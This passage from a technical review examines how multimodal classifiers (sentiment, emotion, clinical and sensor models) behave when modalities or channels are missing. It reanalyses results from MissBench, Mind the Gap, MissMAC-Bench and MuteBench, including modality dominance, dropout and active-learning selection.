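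Imbalance in training seems to play some part. BALM changes how a network trains but not the missing rates or the test, so its gains can't come from an easier test. It rescales features, and it also slows down encoders that are learning quickly so that slower ones can catch up. With language missing from 70% of IEMOCAP samples and video from 30%, BALM raised the accuracy of MMDFN, another emotion network, from 57.9% to 64.0%. With language missing from only 30%, the same network gained 1.4 and 0.7 points. On CMU-MOSEI, no network gained more than 1.7 points in any setting.

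To separate the two effects fully, a researcher would train one model with equal rates and another with unequal rates, then compare their scores on each of the seven combinations. Pham and colleagues calculate such scores on complete test data to compute their equity index, the MEI, but report only the index.

### What the Modality Learning Index measures

MissBench also includes a measure of imbalance during training, the Modality Learning Index (MLI). The calculation is:

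1. At each training step, average the loss over the samples that contain modality m.
2. Calculate the gradient of that loss for each part of the network, and average the sizes of these gradients. Call the result G_m.
3. Calculate δ_m, the absolute change in G_m since the previous step.
4. Calculate how far each δ_m is from the average of all the modalities' δ at that step, and average these distances over all steps and modalities.
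5. Divide by the largest average δ at any step, and take the M-th root, where M is the number of modalities.

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that the gradients for different modalities change less evenly.

The MLI cannot detect dominance that arises because one modality is harder to learn from. If the training data are complete, the loss in step 1 covers the same samples for every modality, so all the gradients are identical and the MLI is zero, as it would be for the VGGSound network that hardly learned from video. As more data go missing, the groups of samples overlap less and the MLI tends to rise, whichever modality the model relies on. The MLI also measures changes in the gradients instead of their sizes, so one modality could have a gradient ten times larger than another's throughout training without raising the index.

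The reported values do not support a simple link between unequal missing rates and the MLI either. Pham and colleagues write that unequal rates consistently increased the MLI for every pair of modalities, but their table shows lower values with unequal rates in all six comparisons for audio with video. On CMU-MOSEI with all three modalities, the MLI was lower with unequal rates in six of nine comparisons. Four averages for one method on IEMOCAP also appear, with the same standard deviations, under a different method on CMU-MOSI, which is probably a copying error.

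### Rare combinations

High missing rates make some combinations very rare, even if every modality appears reasonably often. At MissBench's highest unequal rates, only 1.7% of samples have all three modalities, or about 22 of the 1,284 training clips in CMU-MOSI. A missing rate of 70% for each modality would leave about 53. A model can learn how modalities complement each other only from samples that contain them together, so it has very few examples for learning to combine all three.

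Wu and colleagues study this in medical data, where they call a combination rare if fewer than about 15% of samples have it. Their basic model often did worse on rare combinations. When it classified breast density from mammograms, it got 81.8% right with all four types of image and between 70.7% and 78.1% on four rare combinations. But the pattern did not hold when it predicted deaths in intensive care from diagnosis codes, notes and laboratory results. It scored highest (89.3%) on patients with only diagnosis codes and lowest (67.8%) on patients with only laboratory results, and both groups were rare. Different combinations contain different information and come from different patients, so a low score may not be due to rarity.

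Their explanation is that the rare combinations have too little influence on training. They compared the direction of each combination's gradient with that of the whole dataset's gradient, and found that the gradients of rare combinations increasingly diverged from it during training. Some divergence is expected, because the common combinations supply most of the dataset's gradient.

If neglect during training causes the low scores, giving the neglected combinations more weight should raise their scores. Wu and colleagues tried GroupDRO, an existing method that increases the weight of the combinations with the highest loss. On the intensive-care data, overall accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.3%, but accuracy on each of the three rare combinations fell by between 2 and 4 points. One of these was the combination with only laboratory results, which already had the lowest accuracy. Their own method,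 which uses reweighting and also adjusts the fusion step for each combination, reached 86.1%. On the mammograms, removing the reweighting from that method lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while removing the adjustments lowered it by 0.7. Neglect during training may therefore explain less of the gap than the gradients suggest.

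## A controlled experiment with one frequent and one rare modality

In real datasets, a rare modality usually differs from a common one in other ways. It may be harder to learn, carry more information or come from sicker patients, so a low score without the common modality can have several causes. In *Mind the Gap*, Eisenhardt and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the data themselves. In one setting, two images show the same shape, drawn by the same program, and differ only in how often they are available. The researchers tested every trained model on each image alone and on both together.

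### Choosing which samples to label

The experiment is also a study of active learning, which tries to reduce the cost of labelling data by letting the model's results guide which samples people label next. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, describe the usual loop:

1. Label a small starting set of samples.
2. Train a classifier on them.
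3. Use the classifier's predictions to select the unlabelled samples that seem most informative.
4. Label these and add them to the training set.
5. Retrain, and repeat until the classifier is good enough.

A selection method is useful only if it beats random sampling. It can also reinforce a dependence on one modality, because the model's current state determines what data it gets next. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2023) found this reinforcement with recipes and their photographs in *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification*. Standard selection methods favoured samples with informative text, and random selection gave the best accuracy on the photographs alone.

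Eisenhardt and colleagues compared random selection with six other methods:

| Method | Samples it selects |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Those for which the predicted probabilities are most evenly spread over the classes |
| BALD | Those on which randomly thinned copies of the network disagree most |
| KCG | Those least similar to the samples already labelled |
| BADGE | A varied set of those that would change the model most |
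| BMMAL | As BADGE, but favouring samples to which both modalities contribute |
| GRACE | As BADGE, but also weighing how typical and how easy a sample is |

They ran every method with low, medium and high numbers of labels. At the high level, the 10-class settings start with 1,000 labelled samples and reach 10,000 in the tenth round, and the 100-class settings go from 5,000 to 50,000. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for random selection at the high level, so they don't reflect any deliberate choice of samples.

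### The images and the four settings

Each synthetic image shows an object with one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, on a background with its own colour and texture. The design extends Trifeature, an image set from *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), which examined the features that networks learn. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) had already used pairs of Trifeature images as two modalities. Eisenhardt and colleagues made the task harder by erasing parts of the object and varying the shades of each colour.

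| Setting | First input | Second input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and rare | Image, missing 90% of the time | Image, missing 10% of the time | The shape, which is the same in both |
| Easy and hard | CIFAR-10 photograph | MNIST handwritten digit | The class, with each kind of photograph paired with one digit |
| Unique information | Image | Image with the same shape | The shape and the first image's texture |
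| Complementary information | Image | Image | The first image's texture and the second image's shape |

The easy-and-hard setting uses existing datasets because the features of the synthetic images are about equally difficult. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, which are much harder to classify than digits.

In all four settings, each input has its own encoder, an image network called EfficientNet-B0. A small transformer fuses the encoders' outputs, and a final layer outputs the prediction. Eisenhardt and colleagues trained each model three times, with different seeds and training/validation splits but the same test set. They did this both with and without modality dropout.

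### How often each image appears

In the frequent and rare setting, both images would be missing from 9% of samples (0.9 × 0.1). The program keeps one of them at random in those cases, so the images are available slightly more often than the missing rates suggest. If the program otherwise removes the two images independently, the samples divide as follows:

| Available | Calculation | Share of samples |
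|---|---|---|
| Both images | 0.1 × 0.9 | 9% |
| Only the rare image | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09 / 2 | 5.5% |
| Only the frequent image | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.09 / 2 | 85.5% |

The rare image therefore appears in 14.5% of samples and the frequent one in 94.5%. Of the 10,000 samples in the last round, about 1,450 contain the rare image, but only 550 contain it without the frequent one.

### Converting the learning-curve score to accuracy

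The paper reports the area under the learning curve (AULC), which adds up balanced accuracy over the rounds of labelling. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends this kind of summary because it doesn't require an arbitrary target accuracy. With random selection and many labels, the AULC is 1.01 for the rare image alone, 7.94 for both images and 7.95 for the frequent image alone.

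These numbers need converting before they mean much, and the printed formula contains an error. It subtracts each round's accuracy from the next, so the terms cancel and leave half of the final accuracy, which cannot exceed 0.5. The trapezoid rule, the standard way to calculate such an area, adds them instead:

AULC = Σ ½ · (ACC(i+1) + ACC(i)), for i from 0 to N − 1,

where ACC(i) is the accuracy after round i, N is the number of rounds and ACC(0) is 0. With ten rounds at a constant 10%, the first term is 0.05 and the other nine are 0.10 each, for a total of 0.95. Chance is 10% with ten shapes, so a score of 1.01 means that the model can do almost nothing with the rare image alone.

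The reported scores fit a slightly different calculation better. If the curve starts at the first trained model instead of at zero, ten rounds have nine intervals, so the maximum score is 9 and constant 10% accuracy gives 0.90. Many of the near-chance scores in the synthetic settings are between 0.90 and 0.95, and none is lower. The medical data, described below, give stronger evidence. With few labels, the scores for heart recordings alone are between 4.60 and 4.73 on a task where chance is 50%. Dividing by 9.5 would put all seven selection methods below chance, while dividing by 9 gives 51% to 53%.

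The accuracies below therefore come from dividing by 9 and are approximate averages over the ten rounds. The paper also multiplies some scores by ten, because an input that reveals only half of a 100-class label cannot give more than 10% accuracy. The next table shows those scores without that scaling.

| Setting | Available at test time | Without modality dropout (%) | With modality dropout (%) |
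|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and rare | Rare image | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| | Frequent image | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| | Both | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Easy and hard | Photograph | 47.0 | 56.7 |
| | Digit | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| | Both | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Unique information | Image with shape and texture | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| | Image with shape only | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| | Both | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Complementary information | Image that gives the texture | 9.9 | 9.8 |
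| | Image that gives the shape | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| | Both | 72.8 | 27.7 |

### Why the rare image is almost useless

In the frequent and rare setting, removing the frequent image eliminates 98% of the performance above chance, while removing the rare image does not reduce performance. The frequent image is clearly dominant, although a perfect classifier could identify the shape from either image.

A shortage of rare images doesn't fully explain the result. In the medium-label version, the training set grows from 250 to 2,500 samples. It contained an average of about 830 frequent images over the first six rounds, close to the average of 800 rare images over all ten rounds of the high-label version. The frequent image averaged 61% over the ten medium-label rounds, so even if it had reached 100% in the last four, it must have averaged more than 33% in the first six. The rare image averaged only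 11% in the high-label version, with a similar number of examples.

The shared training error described in the previous section could account for the difference. About 62% of the samples with the rare image also contain the frequent one, which can remove most of the error before the rare image's encoder has learned much. That leaves the samples where the rare image appears alone, and there are only 550 of those by the last round. The frequent image also stayed near chance in the low-label version, where it ended with about 470 examples, so 550 useful examples may be too few.

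Modality dropout raised accuracy on the rare image by less than half a point. It is meant to help by creating more examples of the rare image alone, but only 9% of samples contain both images, so it can turn at most about 900 of the final 10,000 samples into extra examples of this kind.

### Dropout with an easy modality and with unique information

The photographs and digits are both always present in training, so frequency can't explain the imbalance between them. Without dropout, removing the digit costs 58% of the performance above chance, which makes the digit dominant under the rule used earlier. With dropout, the share falls to 48%, just under the rule's threshold of one half. The same encoder gets 57% from photographs with dropout and 47% without it, so the model trained without dropout failed to learn some of the usable information in the photographs.

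Adding the photograph to the digit raises accuracy from about 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors. The model probably uses the photograph when the digit is hard to read. Eisenhardt and colleagues' claim that their networks largely ignore the weaker modality is therefore too strong for this setting.

In the unique information setting, the first image is rightly dominant because it contains the whole label. The second image shows only the shape, so accuracy with it alone cannot exceed 10%. Dropout raises that accuracy from 2.0% to 7.1%, which means the model identifies the shape in roughly 71% of cases instead of 20%. Accuracy with both images also rises by about a percentage point, so the extra robustness involves no trade-off in this setting.

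### When the label needs both images

In the complementary setting without dropout, the model is far more accurate with both images than with either alone. Its accuracy is 9.9% with the image that gives the texture, 7.3% with the one that gives the shape and 72.8% with both. The paper prints scaled scores of 8.88, 6.60 and 6.55 for these cases, which are easy to misread as showing that adding the second image to the first makes the model worse.

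The scaled scores do have a useful meaning. A model that receives only the texture image has to guess among ten shapes, so its accuracy is a tenth of its success at identifying textures. The scores of 8.88 and 6.60 therefore correspond to about 98.7% success on texture and 73.3% on shape. To get the whole label right, the model needs both parts. If its mistakes on the two parts are independent, its accuracy should be

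0.987 × 0.733 = 72.4%,

which is very close to the observed 72.8%. With dropout, the calculation is 0.984 × 0.282 = 27.8%, compared with an observed 27.7%. The rule is less exact with fewer labels. At the medium level it predicts 57%, and the observed value is 61%. Some difference is expected, because both skills improve over the rounds and the product of two averages is then lower than the average of the products.

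The model needs both images, as any model would on this task, although Eisenhardt and colleagues count this setting as another case of reliance on one modality. Removing the shape image eliminates 88% of the performance above chance, and removing the texture image eliminates 91%. The model has certainly learned textures better than shapes, but neither image is dominant.

The setting is also a mild test of complementary information. *SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues, 2026) counts information as complementary only if it goes beyond what each input's separate relation to the label can provide. This setting has none by that definition, because the label is a combination of texture and shape, and each image provides unique information by determining one of the two. In the XOR task described earlier, by contrast, neither input alone helps predict the label.

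Stricter tasks are harder for networks to learn. *InfMasking* (2026) tests several training methods on pairs of Trifeature images. All the methods recognised a shared shape almost perfectly, but on a task about how texture and colour combine, some stayed close to chance (50%) and the best reached 77.0%.

Kontras and colleagues built a dataset in which 10% of the samples were XOR problems and one input was enough for the rest. An ordinary network scored 94.4% overall but only 50.1% on the XOR samples, which is chance. Its training error on the XOR samples fell to zero while its validation error rose, because it had memorised the answers instead of learning the rule.

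### Why dropout hurts in this setting

Dropout reduced the joint AULC in the complementary setting from 6.55 to 2.49, or from 72.8% to 27.7% accuracy. Success on texture hardly changed, but success on shape fell from 73% to 28%. The three runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 1.19 without dropout and 1.54 with it, but dropout lowered the joint score for all seven selection methods at all three label levels.

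Such a large loss is unusual. *AffectVerse* (2026), an emotion-recognition model, lost 0.57 points on complete inputs with a dropout rate of 15% and 1.95 points with 30%. The higher rate also cut the gap between complete and incomplete inputs from 5.12 points to 0.66. *PULSE* (2026) applied 30% dropout to a classifier of daily activities that uses motion capture, muscle sensors, eye tracking and inertial sensors. Dropout changed accuracy on complete inputs from 48.3% to 49.9%, which is within the noise, and improved accuracy when motion capture was missing. In these tasks, the remaining inputs presumably often contained enough information for a good answer.

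In the complementary setting, nothing in the texture image indicates the shape when dropout hides the shape image. The network should then spread its probability over ten classes, but a large network can lower its training error further by memorising which label goes with each texture image. After that, little error remains from which to learn shapes when both images are present. Eisenhardt and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why the network still learned texture but not shape, which was apparently slower to learn. They also don't state the dropout rate, and a lower one might do less damage.

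The usual theory of modality competition doesn't explain the loss as easily. If the model identifies only the texture, it still has ten classes to choose from, so most of the error remains for the shape encoder to learn from.

Kontras and colleagues' method, SynIB, hides part of the input during training, as dropout does, but penalises the model for being confident when part of the input is hidden. On the XOR samples, this raised accuracy from 50% to 89%. They also tested four methods for balancing modalities on real data and found inconsistent gains on the samples that every single-modality model got wrong. Modality dropout was not among the four, but the result suggests that making a model use its modalities more equally doesn't teach it to combine them.

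### Selecting samples can make the rare image useful

The abstract of *Mind the Gap* states that existing selection methods do not reduce the reliance on one modality. The frequent and rare setting is an exception, as the paper's own discussion acknowledges. These are the results with many labels and modality dropout:

| Selection method | Rare image (%) | Frequent image (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
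| Random | 11.2 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| KCG | 11.4 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| BADGE | 12.6 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| BMMAL | 24.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| GRACE | 24.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| BALD | 42.1 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| Entropy | 60.6 | 83.2 | 89.6 |

Entropy selection raised the AULC for the rare image from 1.01 to 5.45, or from 11% to 61%. Removing the frequent image now reduces performance above chance by only 36%, so that image is no longer dominant. However, performance on the frequent image alone fell by five points. The result also confirms that the model trained with random selection had a hidden dependence, because the same network could learn to use the rare image from the same number of labels.

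All seven models have accuracies between 87.8% and 89.6% on complete inputs, so these accuracies give almost no information about which ones still work when the frequent image is missing.

Entropy selection probably works here because it requests labels for the samples that best train the neglected encoder. A model that has learned only from frequent images cannot classify a sample that lacks one, so it gives similar probabilities to several classes, and entropy selection picks that sample. BMMAL and GRACE, the two methods designed for multimodal data, did much worse than entropy selection, and their results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of about 2 on average scores of 2.2.

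KCG's advantage depends on the number of labels. With few labels, no method scored much above chance on the rare image. At the medium level, KCG was best, scoring 55% on the rare image compared with 39% for entropy. At the high level, KCG was no better than random.

Selection did little for the weaker modality in the other settings. With many labels, random selection improved accuracy the most of the seven methods, both on the photographs in the easy and hard setting and on the second image in the unique information setting. In the easy and hard setting, every sample contains both inputs, so no choice of samples can provide a photograph without its digit. Selection can only favour samples with unclear digits, and MNIST has few of those. Shen and colleagues saw a similar limit on the VGGSound videos. With 25,000 labels, joint accuracy was 45.8% with BMMAL and 43.5% with random selection, but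 accuracy on the picture alone was 23.1% with BMMAL and 22.9% with random selection.

In the complementary setting without dropout, all six methods beat random selection at the high level, with joint accuracies of 78% to 88% compared with 73%. Results varied too much between runs to say which method was best. At the medium level, the methods did not consistently beat random selection.

Eisenhardt and colleagues also rank the methods on the weaker modality in each setting and add up the ranks. Entropy has the worst total at the high level, although it produced the largest improvement in the comparison. It ranked first in the setting with one frequent and one rare modality, and last or nearly last in the other three. The total would therefore mislead a developer whose data often lack one modality.

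### Recipes and patient records

Eisenhardt and colleagues then tried two real datasets, using modality dropout for both because it had helped in preliminary runs. Food101 is the set of recipes and photographs mentioned earlier, which covers 101 kinds of food. MIMIC-IV contains hospital records, from which they took blood tests and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) made within a day of admission. The task was to predict whether the patient would die within a year. With random selection and many labels, the scores convert as follows:

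| Dataset | Weaker modality alone (%) | Stronger modality alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 15 (photograph) | 56 (text) | 61 |
| MIMIC-IV | 58 (ECG) | 74 (blood tests) | 74 |

The Food101 figures use a divisor of 4 because that experiment had only five rounds at this level. Chance is about 1% for Food101 and 50% for MIMIC-IV. Removing text therefore eliminates 77% of the performance above chance on Food101, and removing blood tests eliminates 66% on MIMIC-IV, so both modalities are dominant.

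The weaker modality helps on Food101, where the photograph raises accuracy by about five points when the text is present, but on MIMIC-IV the ECG adds nothing measurable to the blood tests. The network may have learned too little from the ECGs, or the ECGs may contain little information about survival that the blood tests don't. A classifier trained only on ECGs would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

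On Food101, Ma and colleagues' image-only model got 71.5%, far above the 15% here. This is some evidence that the network in this experiment made too little use of the photographs, though their model was a different network trained on more data.

The whole Food101 classifier was also weak. In *Mind the Gap*, it averaged only 36% at the medium level, over rounds with 1,010 to 10,100 labels, and its results varied widely between runs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Label What Matters*, got 84.7% on Food101 with 3,000 randomly chosen labels, using a large pretrained image network and a pretrained language model. The Food101 results in *Mind the Gap* are therefore better evidence about poorly trained classifiers than about good ones. The comparison of selection methods on this dataset also calls for caution, because Lüth and colleagues warn that tuning a classifier properly can improve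 it more than a clever selection method does.

Better training doesn't necessarily stop text from dominating. Zeng and colleagues designed their selection method to balance the modalities, and it reached 86.5% on Food101. But as the number of labels grew, the measured contribution of text rose and the contribution of the photographs fell.

Selection methods did not help the weaker modality on either dataset. On Food101, BALD raised joint accuracy at the medium level from 36% to 50%, but the improvement came from text, where accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. Accuracy on the photographs alone fell from 12% to 10%. On MIMIC-IV with many labels, all six methods gave lower accuracy on the ECG alone than random selection did.

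### Two modalities, one architecture and three runs

With only two modalities, the experiment could not include a case like the duplicate motion sensors, where two inputs can substitute for each other while a third is missing. Every model also used the same design, with separate encoders followed by a transformer. Eisenhardt and colleagues note that networks that combine the inputs earlier or use cross-attention might behave differently.

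Three runs per setting are enough to detect the largest effects, such as the improvement from entropy selection, but not to rank methods that differ by a few points. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* cites a finding that the reported performance of random selection varied by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. In *Mind the Gap*, the row for KCG in the unique information setting without dropout has standard deviations of exactly 0.00 for all three results at the high level, which suggests that only one run contributed.

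The AULC also does not show when a model learned. A score of 1.01 for the rare image could mean 11% accuracy throughout, or 10% for nine rounds and 32% in the last. In the second case, the encoder would have just started to learn when the experiment stopped, and more labels might have ended the dependence with the same selection method. The final model's accuracy on each combination would distinguish the two cases.

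## How sentiment, clinical and sensor classifiers perform on partial input

In sentiment analysis, the transcript usually carries most of the information, so a model can easily neglect the voice and the face. Meng and colleagues tested twelve models on the CMU-MOSI film reviews with whole modalities missing. Two of them, NIAT and GCNet, are the pair mentioned at the start of this reference, whose scores on complete inputs differ by only 0.04 points. NIAT trains on artificially noisy inputs, and GCNet fills in missing data from the surrounding conversation. These are their F1 scores on all seven combinations:

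| Available | NIAT | GCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Language, video and audio | 83.16 | 83.20 |
| Language and video | 81.75 | 83.58 |
| Language and audio | 82.03 | 84.73 |
| Video and audio | 43.58 | 70.02 |
| Language | 80.72 | 81.12 |
| Video | 42.79 | 59.67 |
| Audio | 42.10 | 68.07 |

A classifier that always answers "negative" gets an F1 of about 42.3 on this dataset. NIAT's scores without language are all within 1.3 points of that, so it gets almost nothing from audio and video. Taking away language removes at least 97% of NIAT's performance above this baseline, whichever other modalities are present. For GCNet, the loss is 32% when both other modalities remain, 39% with only audio and 58% with only video. Under the rule, language is dominant only if the loss is more than half in every case, so it is dominant in NIAT but not in GCNet.

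The Shapley values show the same contrast. Language accounts for 39.1 of NIAT's 40.9 points above the baseline. In GCNet, language accounts for 24.1 points, audio for 10.8 and video for 6.0.

These two models are fairly typical. Eleven of the twelve scored between 82.4 and 86.8 on complete inputs, but ten of these models ranged from 43.6 to 84.5 without language.

Other models, such as DMD, evidently perform poorly on incomplete input even when language, the most informative modality, is present. DMD scored 84.5 on complete inputs but only 68.5 without audio, although it scored just 43.3 on audio alone, close to the baseline. With language alone it scored 69.0, compared with NIAT's 80.7.

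GCNet's robustness to missing inputs may come with lower scores on complete ones. On CMU-MOSEI, GCNet scored 82.4 on complete inputs and NIAT scored 86.4. Without language, GCNet scored 69.2, while NIAT scored 48.6, the same as a constant answer would.

### The same models in a second benchmark

Lin and colleagues also tested NIAT and GCNet for MissMAC-Bench. They gave every model the same kinds of input features, which makes the comparison fairer because neither model can benefit from a better audio or video encoder. The table shows F1 for the two sentiment datasets and accuracy for the two emotion datasets. MELD, the only new dataset here, contains dialogue from the television series *Friends*.

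| Dataset | NIAT, language only | NIAT, audio and video | GCNet, language only | GCNet, audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 82.8 | 42.3 | 85.0 | 57.2 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 85.5 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 72.2 |
| IEMOCAP | 62.8 | 23.5 | 58.7 | 49.0 |
| MELD | 59.4 | 16.9 | 59.9 | 44.7 |

When language is missing, GCNet does much better than NIAT on all four datasets. On CMU-MOSI, its sentiment ratings from audio and video have a correlation of 0.385 with the human ratings, while NIAT's have a correlation of −0.010. The audio and video therefore contain usable information that NIAT doesn't use, so this is a case of hidden dependence on language. On MELD, though, GCNet gets only 44.7%, less than the 48.1% it would get by always answering "neutral".

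GCNet's advantage may come from its training instead of its design. Meng and colleagues state that every model in their test was trained on complete data. Lin and colleagues, however, barred models from preparing for missing data during training but exempted GCNet. If GCNet was trained on incomplete clips in both studies and NIAT was not, the comparison partly reflects that difference in training.

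The two studies' results differ more on how much the voice and face can contribute. Lin and colleagues tested 26 methods on CMU-MOSI, and with their standard language model, none scored above 58.0 without language. Meng and colleagues report 83.8 for ROSA and 84.5 for their own method, MRCF. MRCF scored 82.4 from audio alone, almost as much as from the transcript alone (84.3).

One possible explanation is that an audio encoder trained on speech could pass on some of the spoken words, so the model would lose much less when the transcript is missing. Lin and colleagues used ImageBind, a general encoder for images and sounds, which may capture words less well. Meng and colleagues say only that their audio features follow earlier work, so the scores aren't enough to tell whether MRCF makes better use of tone of voice or receives more of the words.

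The paper instead credits a training step that makes MRCF's representation of an incomplete clip more like its representation of the complete one. But if the models in this test were trained only on complete clips, as the paper states, that step had no incomplete clips to use.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the usual language model (BERT, with 110 million parameters) with a larger one (DeBERTa, with 434 million). On CMU-MOSI, this raised the language-only scores of nine methods. For eight of them, it also widened the gap between the score with language alone and the score with only audio and video. TFR-Net's score, for example, rose from 84.5 to 86.9 with language alone and fell from 58.0 to 29.5 with only audio and video. This pattern would be expected from modality competition. Some of the widening is less meaningful, though, because a model that always gives the same answer can score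 either 42.3 or 25.1, depending on the answer.

The benchmark doesn't show that one type of method is generally more robust. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment methods, which train a model to represent complete and incomplete inputs similarly, hold up best when few modalities are available, citing NIAT as an example. They also conclude that methods adapting an existing network do worst without language. But in their results without language, the adapted networks did better on average than the alignment methods on CMU-MOSEI and IEMOCAP, and worse on CMU-MOSI and MELD. NIAT holds up well only if language is the modality that remains.

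### Losing part of the transcript

A microphone may cut out for a few seconds instead of failing completely. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) test this kind of partial loss in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, using a network called RM-Net and 4,850 clips from CMU-MOSEI. They remove a continuous stretch from each affected modality, covering all seven possible combinations of text, audio and video. Part of each affected modality usually remains, so the combinations show which modalities are damaged rather than which are missing entirely.

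Tests of RM-Net varied the missing share of each input from zero to 100%. On a rating scale from −3 to +3, its average error was 0.611 with all the audio missing and 0.604 with all the video missing. With 80% of the text missing, the error was slightly higher, at 0.648, but it rose to 0.801 with all the text missing. A few words are often enough to show whether a review is positive, so a test that removes only part of the text can miss most of the dependence on it.

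The final system combines RM-Net with a separate text classifier and labels each clip negative, neutral or positive. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three classes) was 0.655 on undamaged clips and 0.454 with no text. Always answering "positive" would score 0.222, so losing the text removes 46% of the performance above that baseline. Random guessing would score about 0.32, and with that as the baseline the loss is about 61%. Whether text passes the threshold for dominance in this one comparison therefore depends on which baseline is used.

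Kong and colleagues give the text classifier less weight as words disappear. Its weight in the class probabilities falls from 0.80 with a complete transcript to 0.13 when only 40% of the words remain. Adding the text classifier raised macro-F1 by about three points when only audio or video was damaged. With 60% of the text missing, it raised macro-F1 by 0.2 and 0.7 points in two cases and lowered it by 0.3 and 1.4 points in the other two. The losses are small enough to be noise, but the pattern suggests that improving the text branch helps least when much of the text is missing, which is when a system most needs improvement. The team had looked at these test clips during development, so the scores may be slightly too high.

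Kong and colleagues' most useful check compared removing words before and after BERT processes the sentence. BERT reads the whole sentence before it produces a list of numbers for each word, so the numbers for the remaining words can contain traces of the missing ones. In the main tests, they removed words after this step. On validation clips with 40% of each damaged modality missing, macro-F1 was 0.639, no worse than on complete clips (0.634). When they deleted the same words before BERT read the sentence, macro-F1 fell to 0.607. Removing the whole transcript avoids this problem because no words are left to carry the traces.

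### Randomly dropping channels from clinical data

Clinical classifiers often have many more inputs than sentiment models. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) test six architectures on nine datasets, including heart and sleep recordings, intensive-care records and wearable-sensor data. They drop each channel with a probability of 20% or 50%, always keeping at least one. In a separate test, they remove 20% or 50% of the time steps from each channel in short blocks.

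MuteBench drops channels at random instead of testing every combination, of which a standard 12-channel heart recording has 4,095. Each result is therefore an average, so it cannot show whether one channel is indispensable. WESAD, a stress dataset, has only two channels (skin conductance and pulse), so testing all three combinations would have been enough to find out.

Two other features of the test limit what it can show about dependence. For five of the six architectures, the training data had the same share of missing channels as the test data, so a separate model was trained for each missing rate. A channel is also often only part of a modality. The 12 channels of a heart recording all measure the same heartbeat from different positions, and some channels in a heart-sound dataset are single frequency bands from one microphone.

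The six architectures belong to three families. Channel-independent models encode each channel separately before combining them, so a missing channel can't distort the encoding of the others. The shared-specific model has one encoder for features common to all channels and another for each channel's own features. Mixture-of-experts models contain several small networks and a router that selects which ones process each input. The table gives the loss in AUROC, averaged over the nine datasets.

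| Family | Half the channels dropped | Half of each channel's time steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-independent (two models) | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Shared-specific (one model) | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Mixture of experts (three models) | 0.068 | 0.036 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that channel-independent models are the most robust to missing channels. These models are clearly more robust than the mixture-of-experts models. On Chapman-Shaoxing, a set of heart recordings, one channel-independent model's score fell from 0.786 to 0.772 when half the channels were dropped. But the shared-specific model lost less than the channel-independent average on eight of the nine datasets.

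A model's loss can also be small because it performed poorly even with complete data. On Challenge-2012, a set of intensive-care records, the shared-specific model gave every patient the same prediction in some runs, even with complete data, so its small loss there is not evidence of robustness. However, leaving that dataset out barely changes the comparison, and the shared-specific model had the best AUROC of all six models on three other datasets, both with complete data and with half the channels missing. Because the comparison includes only one model from this family, the advantage may come from that model and not from the general design.

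The paper also concludes that a model's family predicts its robustness better than its size does. The evidence about size is weak because the main example, FuseMoE, is a fragile model with inconsistent parameter counts, about 256 million in the text and about 5 million in an appendix table.

AUROC can understate the effect of missing input because it measures only how well a model ranks cases. On PPG-DaLiA, a dataset of daily activities, dropping half the channels lowered the Flex-MoE model's AUROC from 0.930 to 0.876, while its macro-F1, which depends on the model's decisions, fell from 0.631 to 0.479.

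### Dropout beyond the training rate

Maestro, one of the mixture-of-experts models, was trained with modality dropout at a rate that rose from zero to 40% over the first ten rounds of training and then stayed there. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this protects the model only up to the highest rate used in training. On PPG-DaLiA, Maestro's AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.931 with 20% of channels dropped, and to 0.864 with 50% dropped. The drop in AUROC at 50% was the largest of any model on that dataset.

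The averages over all nine datasets fit this explanation. With 20% of channels dropped, Maestro lost 0.018, the same as CLIMB, one of the channel-independent models. With 50% dropped, Maestro lost 0.060 and CLIMB lost 0.032. But MIRA, the other channel-independent model, had no such limit on its training, and its loss also roughly tripled between the two rates. The other models had the advantage of also training at the 50% rate. Testing the explanation directly would require training Maestro with several maximum rates, which the benchmark does not do.

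### When time segments are lost instead

A model that copes well with missing time steps may cope badly with missing channels. The effect is clearest on Challenge-2012, where the task is to predict deaths from 42 measurements over 48 hours. These are the AUROC scores:

| Model | Complete data | Half the channels dropped | Half the time steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maestro | 0.812 | 0.714 | 0.790 |
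| FuseMoE | 0.806 | 0.616 | 0.793 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.767 | 0.717 | 0.742 |
| MIRA | 0.742 | 0.697 | 0.715 |
| CLIMB | 0.697 | 0.667 | 0.674 |
| ShaSpec (shared-specific) | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.628 |

FuseMoE ranks fifth when channels are missing and first when time steps are missing, although its lead over Maestro in the second case is tiny. Each missing block of time covers only a few hours, and a patient's condition often changes slowly enough for the remaining hours to show much the same thing, but a blood test that is missing altogether may have no substitute. A hospital choosing between these models would need to know which kind of missing data is more common there.

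### Why losing a few of 19 sensors hardly matters

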